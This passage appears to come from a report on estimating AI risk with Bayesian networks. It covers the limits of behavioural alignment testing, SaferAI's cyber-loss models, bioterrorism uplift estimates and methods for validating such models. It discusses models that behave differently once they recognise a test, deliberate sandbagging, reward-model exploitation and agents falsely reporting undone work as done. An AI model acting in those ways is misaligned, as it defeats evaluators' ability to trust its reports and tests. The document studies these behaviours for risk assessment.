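Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that no test based only on behaviour can establish that a model is aligned in general. The argument assumes that evaluators see the model's behaviour in only a limited set of situations, that the model can respond to signs that distinguish tests from use, and that at least two possible models behave identically throughout the tests but differently elsewhere. The tests then produce each result with the same probability for both models, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart, and alignment is not statistically identifiable from the tests.

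Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in deployment half the bridges have none. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere. A second depends on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third takes the safe route when it sees guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. All three can pass every test. The second and third need different remedies, because the second lacks a skill and the third has an unwanted aim. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to comply when signs of evaluation were explicit and to behave differently when they were implicit. This shows that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces one.

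The theorem follows almost immediately from the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro does not present it as a universal impossibility result. Behavioural tests can still find faults and measure compliance within the conditions they cover. A lack of identifiability also doesn't make every explanation equally probable. A developer who knows how a model was trained may have good reason to think a hidden test-dependent habit unlikely, and can express that in the prior. But the developer can't claim that the clean record itself ruled the habit out.

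A different reply is that evaluators can remove the signs on which the argument depends. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound on how much this helps:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information about the setting).

The left side is the largest possible difference between an action's probability in tests and its probability in use. The information, measured in nats, is how much the agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, when test and use are equally likely beforehand. If the observations reveal nothing, the agent must behave the same way in both settings.

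For rare failures, the bound is useful only if tests closely match real use. Suppose the only difference between tests and real jobs is a cue that appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real jobs. The rate of false reports could then differ by up to 20 percentage points. With 51% and 49%, it could still differ by two points, or 20,000 false reports in a million jobs. These are upper limits, and an actual agent may ignore the cue completely. But a developer relying on the bound alone to establish a failure rate of one in 100,000 would need tests far closer to real use than anyone is likely to build.

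Some researchers hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will distinguish models that act alike in every test, which it could do in principle. Kovařík and colleagues object that an advanced model might also learn to mislead interpretability methods, though this may be harder than passing a standard benchmark. They are equally unconvinced by the opposite view, that testing will inevitably fail for very capable models and only create false confidence, because neither side has conclusive evidence.

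Developers can also rely less on identifying the model's aims. In the coding agent's network, the log check lowers the probability of an incident whether a false report comes from a hidden habit or an honest mistake. The check has to run on real jobs as well as tests, and the agent must not be able to alter the log.

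## A full application: from cyber benchmark scores to expected losses

The coding agent's developer can convert a rate of false reports into money. Suppose customers give the agent a million jobs a year, 1% of its reports are false, and one false report in 1,000 leads to an incident that costs $135,000 on average. The expected loss is then

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × $135,000 = $1.35 million a year.

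In December 2025, SaferAI published calculations of this kind for nine types of cyberattack, starting from AI benchmark scores. Its method has six steps: choose the scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, choose the benchmarks, estimate how much AI would change each number, and combine the estimates.

### Ransomware without AI

Murray and colleagues listed types of attacker, target and method, and kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI. These range from amateurs redirecting invoice payments to a state agency stealing weapons designs. Every model has the same four factors: the number of groups making this kind of attack, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

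They document one scenario in full, ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. A group of about ten criminals copies a firm's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money to unlock the files and keep the copies private.

Nobody publishes a count of such groups, so Murray and colleagues estimated it by narrowing down a larger population. They assumed that about 700 groups and individuals use ransomware supplied by others, and that 200 of these are groups of the right size. They estimated that 40% of those 200 groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of the groups that do so both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups still left break in by the method in the scenario. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

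They estimated the number of attempts per group per year in three ways. A group's working time would allow about 150, reported successes implied 350, and a steady income would require 400. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. The second and third estimates assume that 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model has a success rate of 6.4%. At that rate, those two estimates would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range.

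A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. Adding the ransom, which is $165,000 when averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't, brings the loss to $815,000. Multiplying the four factors gives

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year.

(Murray and colleagues round the loss to $0.8 million and get $102 million.)

They also checked the result against known ransom payments. In the model, each group collects about $2.1 million a year. Scaling from the scenario's 100 criminals to an assumed 3,000 worldwide gives roughly $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransoms that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024. But this check doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the loss.

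### Multiplying the stages

The success rate of 6.4% comes from splitting an attack into stages. Two stages of preparation always succeed in the model, and the other nine have these most likely probabilities:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064.

This multiplication does not require the stages to be independent. By the product rule,

P(success) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × P(*s*₃ | *s*₁, *s*₂) × …,

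where *s*₁ is success at the first stage, and so on. Each probability is conditional on the attacker having passed all the earlier stages. SaferAI asks experts to assume only that the previous stage succeeded, which amounts to the same thing if nobody can reach a stage without passing the ones before it.

The experts must estimate the chance of passing each stage given that the attacker passed the earlier ones. Suppose an attacker passes each of two stages 90% of the time at the careless half of firms and 10% of the time at the careful half. An expert who pictures an average firm at each stage would answer 50% both times, which gives an overall success rate of 25%. That is too low, because most attackers who pass the first stage are inside a careless firm, so their chance of passing the second is 82%. The correct overall rate is 0.50 × 0.82, or 41%.

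The model also requires success at every stage, so it assigns no damage to an attack that steals data but fails to encrypt anything, even though such attacks can be expensive. Murray and colleagues note that one well-known ransomware group has increasingly switched to theft alone.

### Adding the benchmarks

The network's starting nodes are an AI model's results on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises from SaferAI's earlier pilot, and BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. No latent capability node sits between these results and the rest of the network. The state of each starting node is the hardest task on that benchmark that the AI model can solve.

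Arrows run from these nodes to the four factors. BountyBench informs the number of groups, the number of attempts and some of the early stages, while Cybench informs some later stages and the losses. Some of these links are weak, and Murray and colleagues concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

SaferAI also has to convert a score into a hardest task, because AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to SaferAI came from an agent that had found five vulnerabilities, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would exceed 113. The agent had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. An expert told that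 the agent could solve tasks 1 to 14 would therefore be estimating the effect of an agent with rather different abilities.

SaferAI then obtained estimates at each level from human experts for the ransomware scenario and from simulated experts for all nine scenarios. The table uses the simulated experts' most likely values. "Late 2025" means the best scores SaferAI had in October 2025. "All tasks" means an AI model that can reliably solve the hardest task SaferAI selected from each benchmark and everything easier.

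| | Without AI | Late 2025 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per success | $0.82m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Product | $104m | $260m | $590m |

No factor even doubles between the first two columns, but together they multiply the loss by 2.5.

### From most likely values to a distribution

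The bottom row is only a rough guide, because multiplying most likely values does not give the most likely total or the average. For example, if the number of groups follows a PERT curve that starts at zero, peaks at 10 and has a 5% chance of exceeding 40, its mean is about 18. Using the mean instead of the peak for this factor alone would nearly double the expected loss.

SaferAI's simulation avoids this error. In each run, the program sets the benchmark results, draws the factors that depend on them from one expert's distributions, and multiplies the factors. In 100,000 runs with the simulated experts, the total loss for late 2025 was most often around $103 million a year, and the middle 90% of runs ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For an AI model that solves all the tasks, the most common total was $196 million, and the middle 90% ranged from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

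These ranges describe uncertainty about the average year. A pessimistic set of assumptions implies an average annual loss of $1.7 billion, and a bad year could be worse. The highest 5% of runs contribute at least $87 million to the mean for late 2025, so the most common total leaves out most of what drives the expected loss. Its closeness to the $102 million estimate without AI doesn't mean that AI makes no difference, because one figure is the peak of a simulated distribution and the other is a product of separate peaks.

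For this scenario, the choice of experts matters as much as the choice of AI model. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Moderate disagreements can produce a gap like this because the factors multiply. If one panel's estimates of the number of groups, the number of attempts and the loss per success are each half the other's, its total is an eighth as large.

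### Results for the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to write personalised emails and collect information about targets. Estimated losses rose again with AI that could solve all the tasks. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

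The count of seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because SaferAI left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. The nine totals also don't add up to worldwide cyber losses, because each scenario is narrow.

The estimated risk from ransomware against large firms and from espionage by a leading state was lower with AI than without it. This was partly because the simulated experts thought the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest of the fall was an artefact of how wide their ranges were. Suppose the estimate without AI is the skewed curve for the number of groups, with a peak at 10 and a mean of 18. A simulated expert who thinks AI will attract one more group might answer 11, with a narrow, symmetrical range from 7 to 15. The mean is then 11, so the expected number of groups falls by almost 40%, although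 the expert predicted an increase.

The same artefact could be hiding part of the increase in the other seven scenarios. One remedy would be to ask experts for the ratio of the value with AI to the value without it, and apply that ratio to the original curve. If they estimate a 10% increase, the whole curve shifts up by 10%, and the mean rises from 18 to about 20.

SaferAI also compared small and large targets to see whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims. For ransomware it found no clear sign of this, since the number of groups attacking small firms increased while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For infrastructure sabotage, AI that solved all the tasks drew relatively more groups towards large facilities, but successful attacks still increased less there than at small ones.

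Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, but think the results can still help set priorities and show the direction of change. That seems reasonable for large differences, but the artefact in the two falling scenarios is a reason to check even the direction before relying on it.

### Which factors account for the change

SaferAI uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the increase among the four factors. The method switches the factors one at a time from their values without AI to their values with AI, repeats this in every possible order, and assigns each factor its average effect across those orders.

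In dollars, the effect of a factor depends on the order. In the ransomware table, raising the chance of success from 6.4% to 14% adds about $125 million if it happens first, and $322 million if it happens last. SaferAI avoids this by using logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The contribution of each factor is then

ln(value with AI / value without AI),

whatever the order. For AI that solves all the tasks, the most likely values in the table give about 46% of the change to the chance of success, 33% to the number of groups, 13% to attempts and 9% to the loss per success. SaferAI uses means instead of most likely values, so its own shares differ.

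A safeguard's value is better calculated by changing its factor and running the network again than by using such a share, because the factors multiply one another. If defenders could bring the chance of success back to 6.4%, for example, they would remove $322 million of the $486 million increase, or about two-thirds.

No factor was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios, and some contributed a lot in one scenario but negatively in another. The number of attempts never contributed most. The reason given in the simulated experts' responses was that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure. When SaferAI divided up the chance of success in the same way, the initial break-in and the final disruption were among the stages that usually contributed more.

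Borgonovo indices measure how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in the total loss. They are based on how much the distribution of the loss changes, on average, when someone learns a factor's true value. A factor that AI leaves unchanged has a Shapley value of zero, but it could still be the largest source of uncertainty. In SaferAI's models, all four factors contributed similarly, and knowing any one of them would not have been enough to explain the spread. Better data on ransom payments alone, for example, would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

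### A year later

The late 2025 estimates used scores of 55% on the Cybench tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted and 12.5% for finding vulnerabilities in BountyBench. These scores are now old, and Astra has since reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Jackson and colleagues, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out new attack strategies from a general goal.

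Either ability seems well beyond the October 2025 setting, so the estimates for AI that solves all the tasks are probably the better guide to the most capable models of 2026. Establishing that a model meets that condition exactly would still require results for individual tasks, ideally on the first attempt, including the last-ranked vulnerability in BountyBench and the Cybench exercise ranked 38th of 42.

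Even if a model met the condition, actual losses could be much lower than the estimate, because SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards on the grounds that determined attackers could still get around them, but suggest adding the probability of access as a further factor. It should apply only to the increase. If attackers had a 30% chance of obtaining the AI of late 2025, the expected loss from the ransomware table would be

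$104 million + 0.30 × ($260 million − $104 million) ≈ $150 million.

Comparing the estimates with recorded losses is harder still. Worldwide totals for ransom payments cover every kind of attacker and victim, and leave out recovery costs. A fair comparison would need data on firms of the same size, attacked in the same way, that includes both ransom payments and recovery costs.

The figures also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. Surveys by the security company Sophos, which Murray and colleagues used for their estimates, put the average ransom at $2 million in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. Average recovery costs also fell by almost half. In the ransomware table, the AI of late 2025 raises the loss per success by only about 12%, which is too small to detect in data that vary this much. In SaferAI's paper on its method, Murray and colleagues argue that if a model forecasts a tenfold increase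 and yearly losses show no visible effect, that would be a clear reason to review the model. An error in a forecast of a twofold increase could go unnoticed for years.

### A network that includes defences

SaferAI's models are best suited to comparing types of attack and exploring how AI might change their cost. They omit defenders' responses because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster. A regulator who wants to know whether AI has given attackers an advantage over defenders needs a graph that includes those responses too.

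Jackson and colleagues sketched such a network for phishing in January 2026. They began with a threshold that a model would cross if it changed attackers' methods faster than defenders could cope. They broke this down into variables such as how well the AI writes, how credible the message is, how skilled the attacker is, how many messages the filters catch and how quickly defenders adapt. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The network is an illustration, and they did not calculate a risk from it.

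Some of the evidence they collected shows why the defence variables matter. In one experiment, people clicked on 54% of the phishing emails that an automated AI system had written, compared with 12% of ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails without any false alarms. If existing filters caught 90% of phishing emails, employees would click on 1.2% of the ordinary ones that attackers send and 5.4% of the AI-written ones. If defenders switched to the AI detector, employees would click on about 1.5% of the AI-written emails, close to the original 1.2%.

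That calculation assumes the detector catches convincing emails as often as clumsy ones. If it misses mainly the convincing ones, expected losses will be higher than calculated, and the network needs an arrow from email quality to the detector.

A fully specified network of this kind can also run backwards, from an outcome to its likely causes. Suppose AI writes 30% of phishing emails and the filters catch both kinds equally often. Given that an employee has clicked on one, the probability that AI wrote it is

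0.30 × 0.54 / (0.30 × 0.54 + 0.70 × 0.12) ≈ 0.66.

SaferAI's network can't be used to work backwards through the stages of an attack, because its experts supplied only the probabilities needed to multiply forwards. The Berkeley design is therefore better for asking which defence would keep AI below a threshold, or what probably caused an incident. To estimate losses, it would also need factors such as the number of emails and the cost of a click.

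### Starting from an experiment with people

A benchmark shows what an AI model can do alone, so SaferAI's experts have to guess how much the model would help a person. A controlled trial measures this uplift directly by comparing people who have the AI with people who don't. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates what one possible trial result would imply for the risk that an individual or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic.

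The hypothetical result is that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti also assumes that a panel of experts finds attack plans made with the AI's help satisfactory. The model has six parameters: how many people are of each type, what share have the technical ability, what share the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how likely an attempt is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

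Under these assumptions, the estimated number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and the 90% range for the higher estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, averaged over many years with no such epidemic and a few with an enormous one.

Ability increases elevenfold but the probability increases only about sevenfold, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than trained laboratory biologists. Modelling intent separately avoids the overestimate that would result from assuming that risk rises in proportion to ability.

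However, the 10-point result is only one of five changes in the model. Righetti also raises the share of people with the ability from 20% to 40% among laboratory biologists, and from 0.1% to 1% among people without a science or engineering degree. The share who would try doubles in both of the less specialised groups. A developer who ran the trial on graduates and found a 10-point increase would have measured only that change, and would still be relying on judgement for the other four.

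Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median probabilities were 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it, and their median estimate of expected deaths with it was 8,000 a year. The report's summary page, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, presents the 0.1% and 0.6% as the author's own conclusion, with about 10,000 expected deaths. The difference between the two versions is small compared with the uncertainty in either, but anyone quoting the estimate should say which one they are using.

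Righetti's model is most useful for deciding in advance which trial result would justify stronger safeguards. It is less useful for AI that doesn't exist yet, since nobody can run a trial with it. Murray and colleagues add that trials are expensive and sometimes impossible, such as those that would need a state's best hackers. Their benchmark approach can produce an estimate in those cases, but the link from score to harm then depends entirely on judgement.

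The two kinds of evidence can also go into one network. Suppose a trial on a simulated company network found that AI raised criminals' success rate at the hardest ransomware stage from 50% to 75%. The developer could replace the experts' guess for that stage with this result. If nothing else changed, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 6.4% to 9.6%, and the expected loss from $104 million to about $156 million a year.

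## Validating a model when outcomes are missing

People usually test a forecast by waiting to see what happens. Models of AI risk can rarely be tested this way, because the harms they forecast are rare and their users are trying to prevent them. If the network assigns the coding agent a high probability of incidents, the developer will withhold the agent and never learn whether the forecast was right.

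Years without an epidemic also do little to validate a model. Righetti put the annual probability of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15% without the AI and about 1.0% with it. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one, so observing ten such years would favour the lower rate by only about 1.1 to one.

Jackson and colleagues note that no objective datasets exist yet for intolerable risk thresholds, and that asking experts whether they broadly agree with a model isn't enough. Several partial checks are still possible. The weaker ones compare the model with people's opinions or other models, and the stronger ones test its predictions against later measurements.

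### Seven kinds of validity

Psychologists have long had to judge tests of things nobody can observe, such as intelligence. *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (Pitchforth and Mengersen, 2013) applies seven kinds of validity from psychology to networks built from expert opinion. The paper's own network models how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. Jackson and colleagues suggest AI versions of five of the seven, and the examples below for convergent and discriminant validity are invented.

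| Kind of validity | What it asks | Example for an AI risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the model fit what the field already knows? | Do its stages match established descriptions of how cyberattacks unfold? |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Do security specialists think it measures what it is meant to measure? |
| Content | Does it include everything relevant and nothing else? | Is social engineering or the discovery of unknown software flaws missing? |
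| Concurrent | Does it agree with related measures or models? | Do its risk estimates rise and fall with the results of red-teaming, in which people try to make the AI model misbehave? |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Does a model of email phishing resemble one of telephone fraud? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? | Does the phishing model differ from one of accidental data leaks? |
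| Predictive | Does it behave like the real system? | Given the data available beforehand, does it predict a known AI-assisted attack? |

Pitchforth and Mengersen consider face validity the weakest of these types of validity, because experts rarely disagree with a network they built themselves. They recommend keeping some experts out of the building so that those experts can review the result. If there are too few experts for that, a builder can at least ask them to judge their own answers as a rival would.

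Content validity covers states as well as variables. Pitchforth and Mengersen give the example of a node with the states "above twelve people" and "below twelve people", which leaves out exactly twelve. The coding agent's network has a similar gap, because a test run that crashes is neither flagged nor clean.

For concurrent validity, Pitchforth and Mengersen look for part of another network, preferably one based on data, that behaves identically to part of the new one. Jackson and colleagues ask only for a correlation with other measures of risk, which is easier to check but weaker evidence. A risk estimate based on benchmark scores would probably correlate with red-teaming results even if it were badly wrong about harm, because more capable AI models tend to do better on both benchmarks and red-teaming.

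One way to check discriminant validity is to show experts the network they were meant to produce alongside other versions, and ask them to pick out the intended one. If they can't distinguish it from a version with several arrows reversed, the arrows probably represent little of what the experts know.

Some checks of predictive validity need no outcome data. In an extreme-conditions test, the builder sets a variable to a value for which the right answer is obvious. If no passengers arrive, the airport network should give a probability of 1 that none are processed. If the coding agent gets no jobs, the probability of an incident should be 0. If a test flags honest and dishonest agents equally often, its result should leave the probability of the tendency at 0.20. The noisy-OR table without a leak would fail such a test.

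Jackson and colleagues suggest testing predictions against past incidents. In one of their examples, from early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. This check is useful, but the network's builders already know about the attack and may have designed the network around it. A network that gave every kind of attack a high probability would also pass. Builders should therefore include attacks that people feared but that didn't happen, and compare the network's predictions with those of another network. If one network gave an attack a probability of 30% and another gave it 3%, the evidence would favour the first by ten to one if the attack happened, but the second by only about 1.4 to one if it didn't.

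Pitchforth and Mengersen set no passing threshold and treat validity as accumulating over many tests. A network could pass the first six kinds of test and misestimate the probability of an incident by a factor of ten, because none of them requires a comparison with real events.

### Changing the numbers

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the answer changes when an uncertain input changes. (The name has nothing to do with a test's sensitivity.) For the coding agent after one clean test, the probability of the tendency is

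prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × specificity].

The original inputs were a prior of 0.20, a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. The table changes one input at a time. The last column shows the value that would bring the answer down to the cut-off of 0.05.

| Input | Range tried | Probability of the tendency | Value needed to reach 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
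| Sensitivity | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.12 to 0.027 | 0.81 |
| Prior | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.017 to 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Specificity | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.086 to 0.070 | None |

The specificity again matters little, but either of the other two inputs could reverse the decision, and their ranges are realistic. If the sensitivity of 0.70 came from a trial in which the test flagged 7 of 10 agents known to have the tendency, its 95% interval under a uniform prior would run from about 0.39 to 0.89.

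Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty. Changing the prior from 0.40 to 0.05 and the sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.90 lowers the posterior probability from 0.27 to 0.006. For larger networks, simulations can vary all the inputs together, as SaferAI did for its cyber models.

Pitchforth and Mengersen point out that the same method works for arrows and states. In the coding agent's network, removing the common cause of the two tests lowered the probability after two clean results from 0.077 to 0.027, as much as raising the sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 did.

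A sensitivity analysis can't show that any input is right, and an answer can be stable because the model omits something that would change it. For example, if the agent recognises every test, the probability stays at 0.20 whatever the tests' sensitivity, but a network with no variable for recognition wouldn't show this.

### Checking the independences and the software

A graph may imply more independence assumptions than its builder notices. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses a six-variable network for a safety system that engineers have both tested and formally verified, meaning proved to match its specification. The paper lists 26 basic independence statements that follow from the graph. Under one of them, someone who already knew the system's exact failure rate and whether its specification was correct could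 not improve a forecast of the test results by learning the outcome of the verification. That outcome could still help someone who knew only that the failure rate was above one in 1,000.

Littlewood and Wright argue that an expert who approves a graph is approving all the independence statements it implies, and so should see them. An expert might accept every arrow but reject one of the statements when it is put into words.

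Data can test some of these statements. *A Graphical Approach to Diagnosing the Validity of the Conditional Independence Assumptions* addresses this problem for networks whose structure may have come from experts. The coding agent's tendency is hidden, but the developer can still test a consequence of independence by running four tests on many agents. For any two tests, let the excess be the share of agents that both tests flag, minus the share that both would flag if flags were handed out at random. If the tests err independently, the excess for tests *i* and *j* is

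prior × (1 − prior) × *d*ᵢ × *d*ⱼ,

where *d* is a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. It follows that

excess₁₂ × excess₃₄ = excess₁₃ × excess₂₄.

If tests 1 and 2 both use short jobs and miss the same agents, the left side will tend to be larger. But the two sides could still be equal if all four tests miss the same agents, so this check can reveal some shared flaws but can't rule out others. It also needs results from far more agents than most developers have.

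Simulated data can test the calculation itself. The analyst draws true values from the priors, simulates test results from those values, and gives the program only the results. After 1,000 repetitions, the program's 90% intervals should contain the true values about 900 times. If the count is only 870, the code probably has a mistake or uses a poor approximation. These simulations can also reveal values that the data can't identify, such as the two combinations of false-report rate and grader accuracy that produced identical votes.

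If the analyst generates and analyses the data with the same graph, the simulation can't test whether the graph is right, so it is worth generating some data from a rival graph too. For example, if the two tests share every flaw in the rival graph but the program assumes independence, it will report a 2.7% probability of the tendency for agents with two clean results, when 7.7% of them have it.

### Predicting results that someone can measure

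A stronger check is to hide some evaluation results and see how well the network predicts them. If the coding agent's two tests err independently, the second should flag 48% of the agents that the first flagged and 15% of the others. If their errors are halfway between independent and fully shared, the figures are 74% and 7%. The developer can record both predictions before running the second test on other agents.

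Holding out whole AI models is a better test than holding out random questions, and holding out the newest models is better still, because the developer will use the network on models that don't exist yet. The predictions should also beat a simple rule, such as assuming that a new model will score the same as the last one. Kearns ran this general kind of test on predictions for high-scoring models, and Lorenz and Fritz ran it on predictions of missing benchmark scores. Success would support the part of the network that links properties to scores, but would provide almost no evidence about the arrow from Tendency to Incident.

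A controlled uplift trial can test a link closer to actual harm. Suppose experts predict that AI raises attackers' success at one stage of a ransomware attack from 50% to 75%. The developer records this prediction, then runs the trial on a simulated company network. With 40 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so a measured gain of 10 points would not clearly contradict the predicted 25. With 200 in each group, the margin is about 9 points, and the same result would be strong evidence against the prediction. The trial would test only one stage, but if the experts were far off, their estimates for similar stages would deserve less trust too.

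### AI models built with a hidden property

Researchers can also create AI models with a known property and see whether a test detects it, which supplies the ground truth missing for ordinary models. If the coding agent's developer trains 100 agents to report undone work as done and the test flags 90 of them, the 95% interval for the test's sensitivity is about 0.83 to 0.94, all of it above the 0.81 needed for release after one clean result.

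Running both tests on the same 100 agents would also show whether the tests share flaws. Two tests with a sensitivity of 0.70 each should miss about 9 agents in common if they are independent, and about 30 if they share every flaw.

In a blind audit, the investigators don't know what the hidden property is. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score an AI model's answers during training. They also confirmed that the model exploited errors it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the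 model, did not.

The result is encouraging for developers, who have that kind of access, but less so for outside testers, who often don't. However, three successes in four attempts are compatible with a success rate from about 28% to 95%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the audit provides little evidence about other hidden objectives. And because the audit didn't include a model without a hidden objective, it doesn't measure how often such teams would raise a false alarm.

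In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study involving UK AISI, one team trained five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability while the rest were innocent. Another team tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not reliably tell them apart from the innocent ones. If such an audit finds no sandbagging, the probability of sandbagging in a network should therefore change very little.

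Built models may be easier or harder to detect than natural cases. A habit trained into a model on purpose may be cruder and more consistent than one that arises from ordinary training, which would make it easier to detect. But a team trying to fool investigators may hide a property better than ordinary training would. The difference could decide whether the coding agent goes on sale. If the test catches 90% of built agents but only 60% of natural ones, the probability that the coding agent has the tendency after a clean result is 0.10, not 0.027.

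Building the habit in several ways would help, because a test that catches every version is more likely to catch a natural one. Including some natural cases would also help. Natural cases of misreported work are plentiful, as Smyth and colleagues' tests showed, but those of something like deliberate sandbagging are much harder to find.

### Software defects, where the outcomes arrived

Software defect prediction is a useful comparison because researchers built networks largely from expert judgement and later saw the outcomes. *Predicting software defects in varying development lifecycles using Bayesian nets* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2006) describes a network that predicts how many defects testers will find in a project. Its variables include the amount of new code, staff experience and testing quality.

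The electronics company Philips tested a Bayesian network on completed projects. The researchers chose 30 of 116 candidate projects. Each had reliable data, had led to a commercial product, was within the network's size range and still had key staff available for interview. The network came from a different development centre with its own culture and methods, which made the test harder to pass.

In the first trial, the predictions and the actual counts had an R² of 0.88, meaning that a straight line relating the two accounted for 88% of the variation. But the line was

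predicted defects = 0.56 × actual defects + 219.

The network would typically have predicted about 275 defects for a project that actually had 100, and about 1,340 for one that had 2,000. Fenton and colleagues call the absolute accuracy "poor". They traced much of the error to one variable, the number of defects already in the code when a project began. Nobody had entered a value for it, so the network used a default. After they added a phase to represent the existing code, R² rose to 0.93, and the line moved closer to perfect agreement, with a slope of 0.87 and an intercept of 91.

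Fenton, Neil and colleagues reported the second, better-known result in *Project Data Incorporating Qualitative Factors for Improved Software Defect Prediction*, which published the data for 31 projects and gave an R² of 0.9311. They describe the network as older than the data, which is true of the original version. But the R² is identical to the revised network's, so the predictions were probably not blind. The first paper also mentions a second round of interviews that improved both the data and the predictions.

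There are other reasons for caution. Managers rated factors such as the effectiveness of their testing only after the projects had ended, when they could already have known how many defects the testers had found. In the published data, the three projects with the most defects, which were also the three largest by code size, account for about two-thirds of the variation in defect counts. A network that predicted these three well could therefore have a high R² and still make large percentage errors on small projects. Code size alone had a correlation of 0.78 with defects, equivalent to an R² of about 0.61, so the network's advantage is only the amount by which its R² exceeds that figure. The network was also tested against defects found in testing, which are only a proxy for the failures that customers experience.

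Fenton and colleagues don't claim that their measurements would apply to other organisations, and they ask for tests on more data. A later thesis, *Modelling Software Reliability Using Hybrid Bayesian Networks*, criticises existing models for relying on expert knowledge and surveys, and adds measured quantities from development and testing.

The first trial is probably the better guide to what an AI risk model can do before any outcomes arrive. The network ranked projects well, but its predicted defect counts were often far off because of one neglected input. The researchers found that input only because they could compare the predictions with actual defect counts. A developer with no incident data could make the same kind of mistake without noticing, which is a good reason to trust a network's rankings more than its absolute probabilities.

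### Counterexamples to calculated confidence

Engineers who certify aircraft, railways and oil platforms often write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve of these proposals, five of which use Bayesian networks.

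They reproduced each proposal's example where they could, then altered it to see whether the method would give an implausible answer. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve proposals, including three of the five that use Bayesian networks. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no reproducible example and the third's was unsuitable for altering, so those three may also be unsound.

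In many of the counterexamples, the calculation hides missing or contrary evidence. Suppose a safety case lists 21 hazards and claims that the developer has dealt with all of them. The evidence gives 95% confidence for each of 20 hazards and none for the last. A method that averages these figures gives about 90% confidence in the claim, although nobody has shown that the last hazard was dealt with.

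Other counterexamples rely on the arbitrary way people divide hazards. If confidence is 95% for each of 21 hazards and the method multiplies these figures, the result is 34%. Splitting every hazard in two and entering 95% for each part lowers the result to 12%, although the system hasn't changed.

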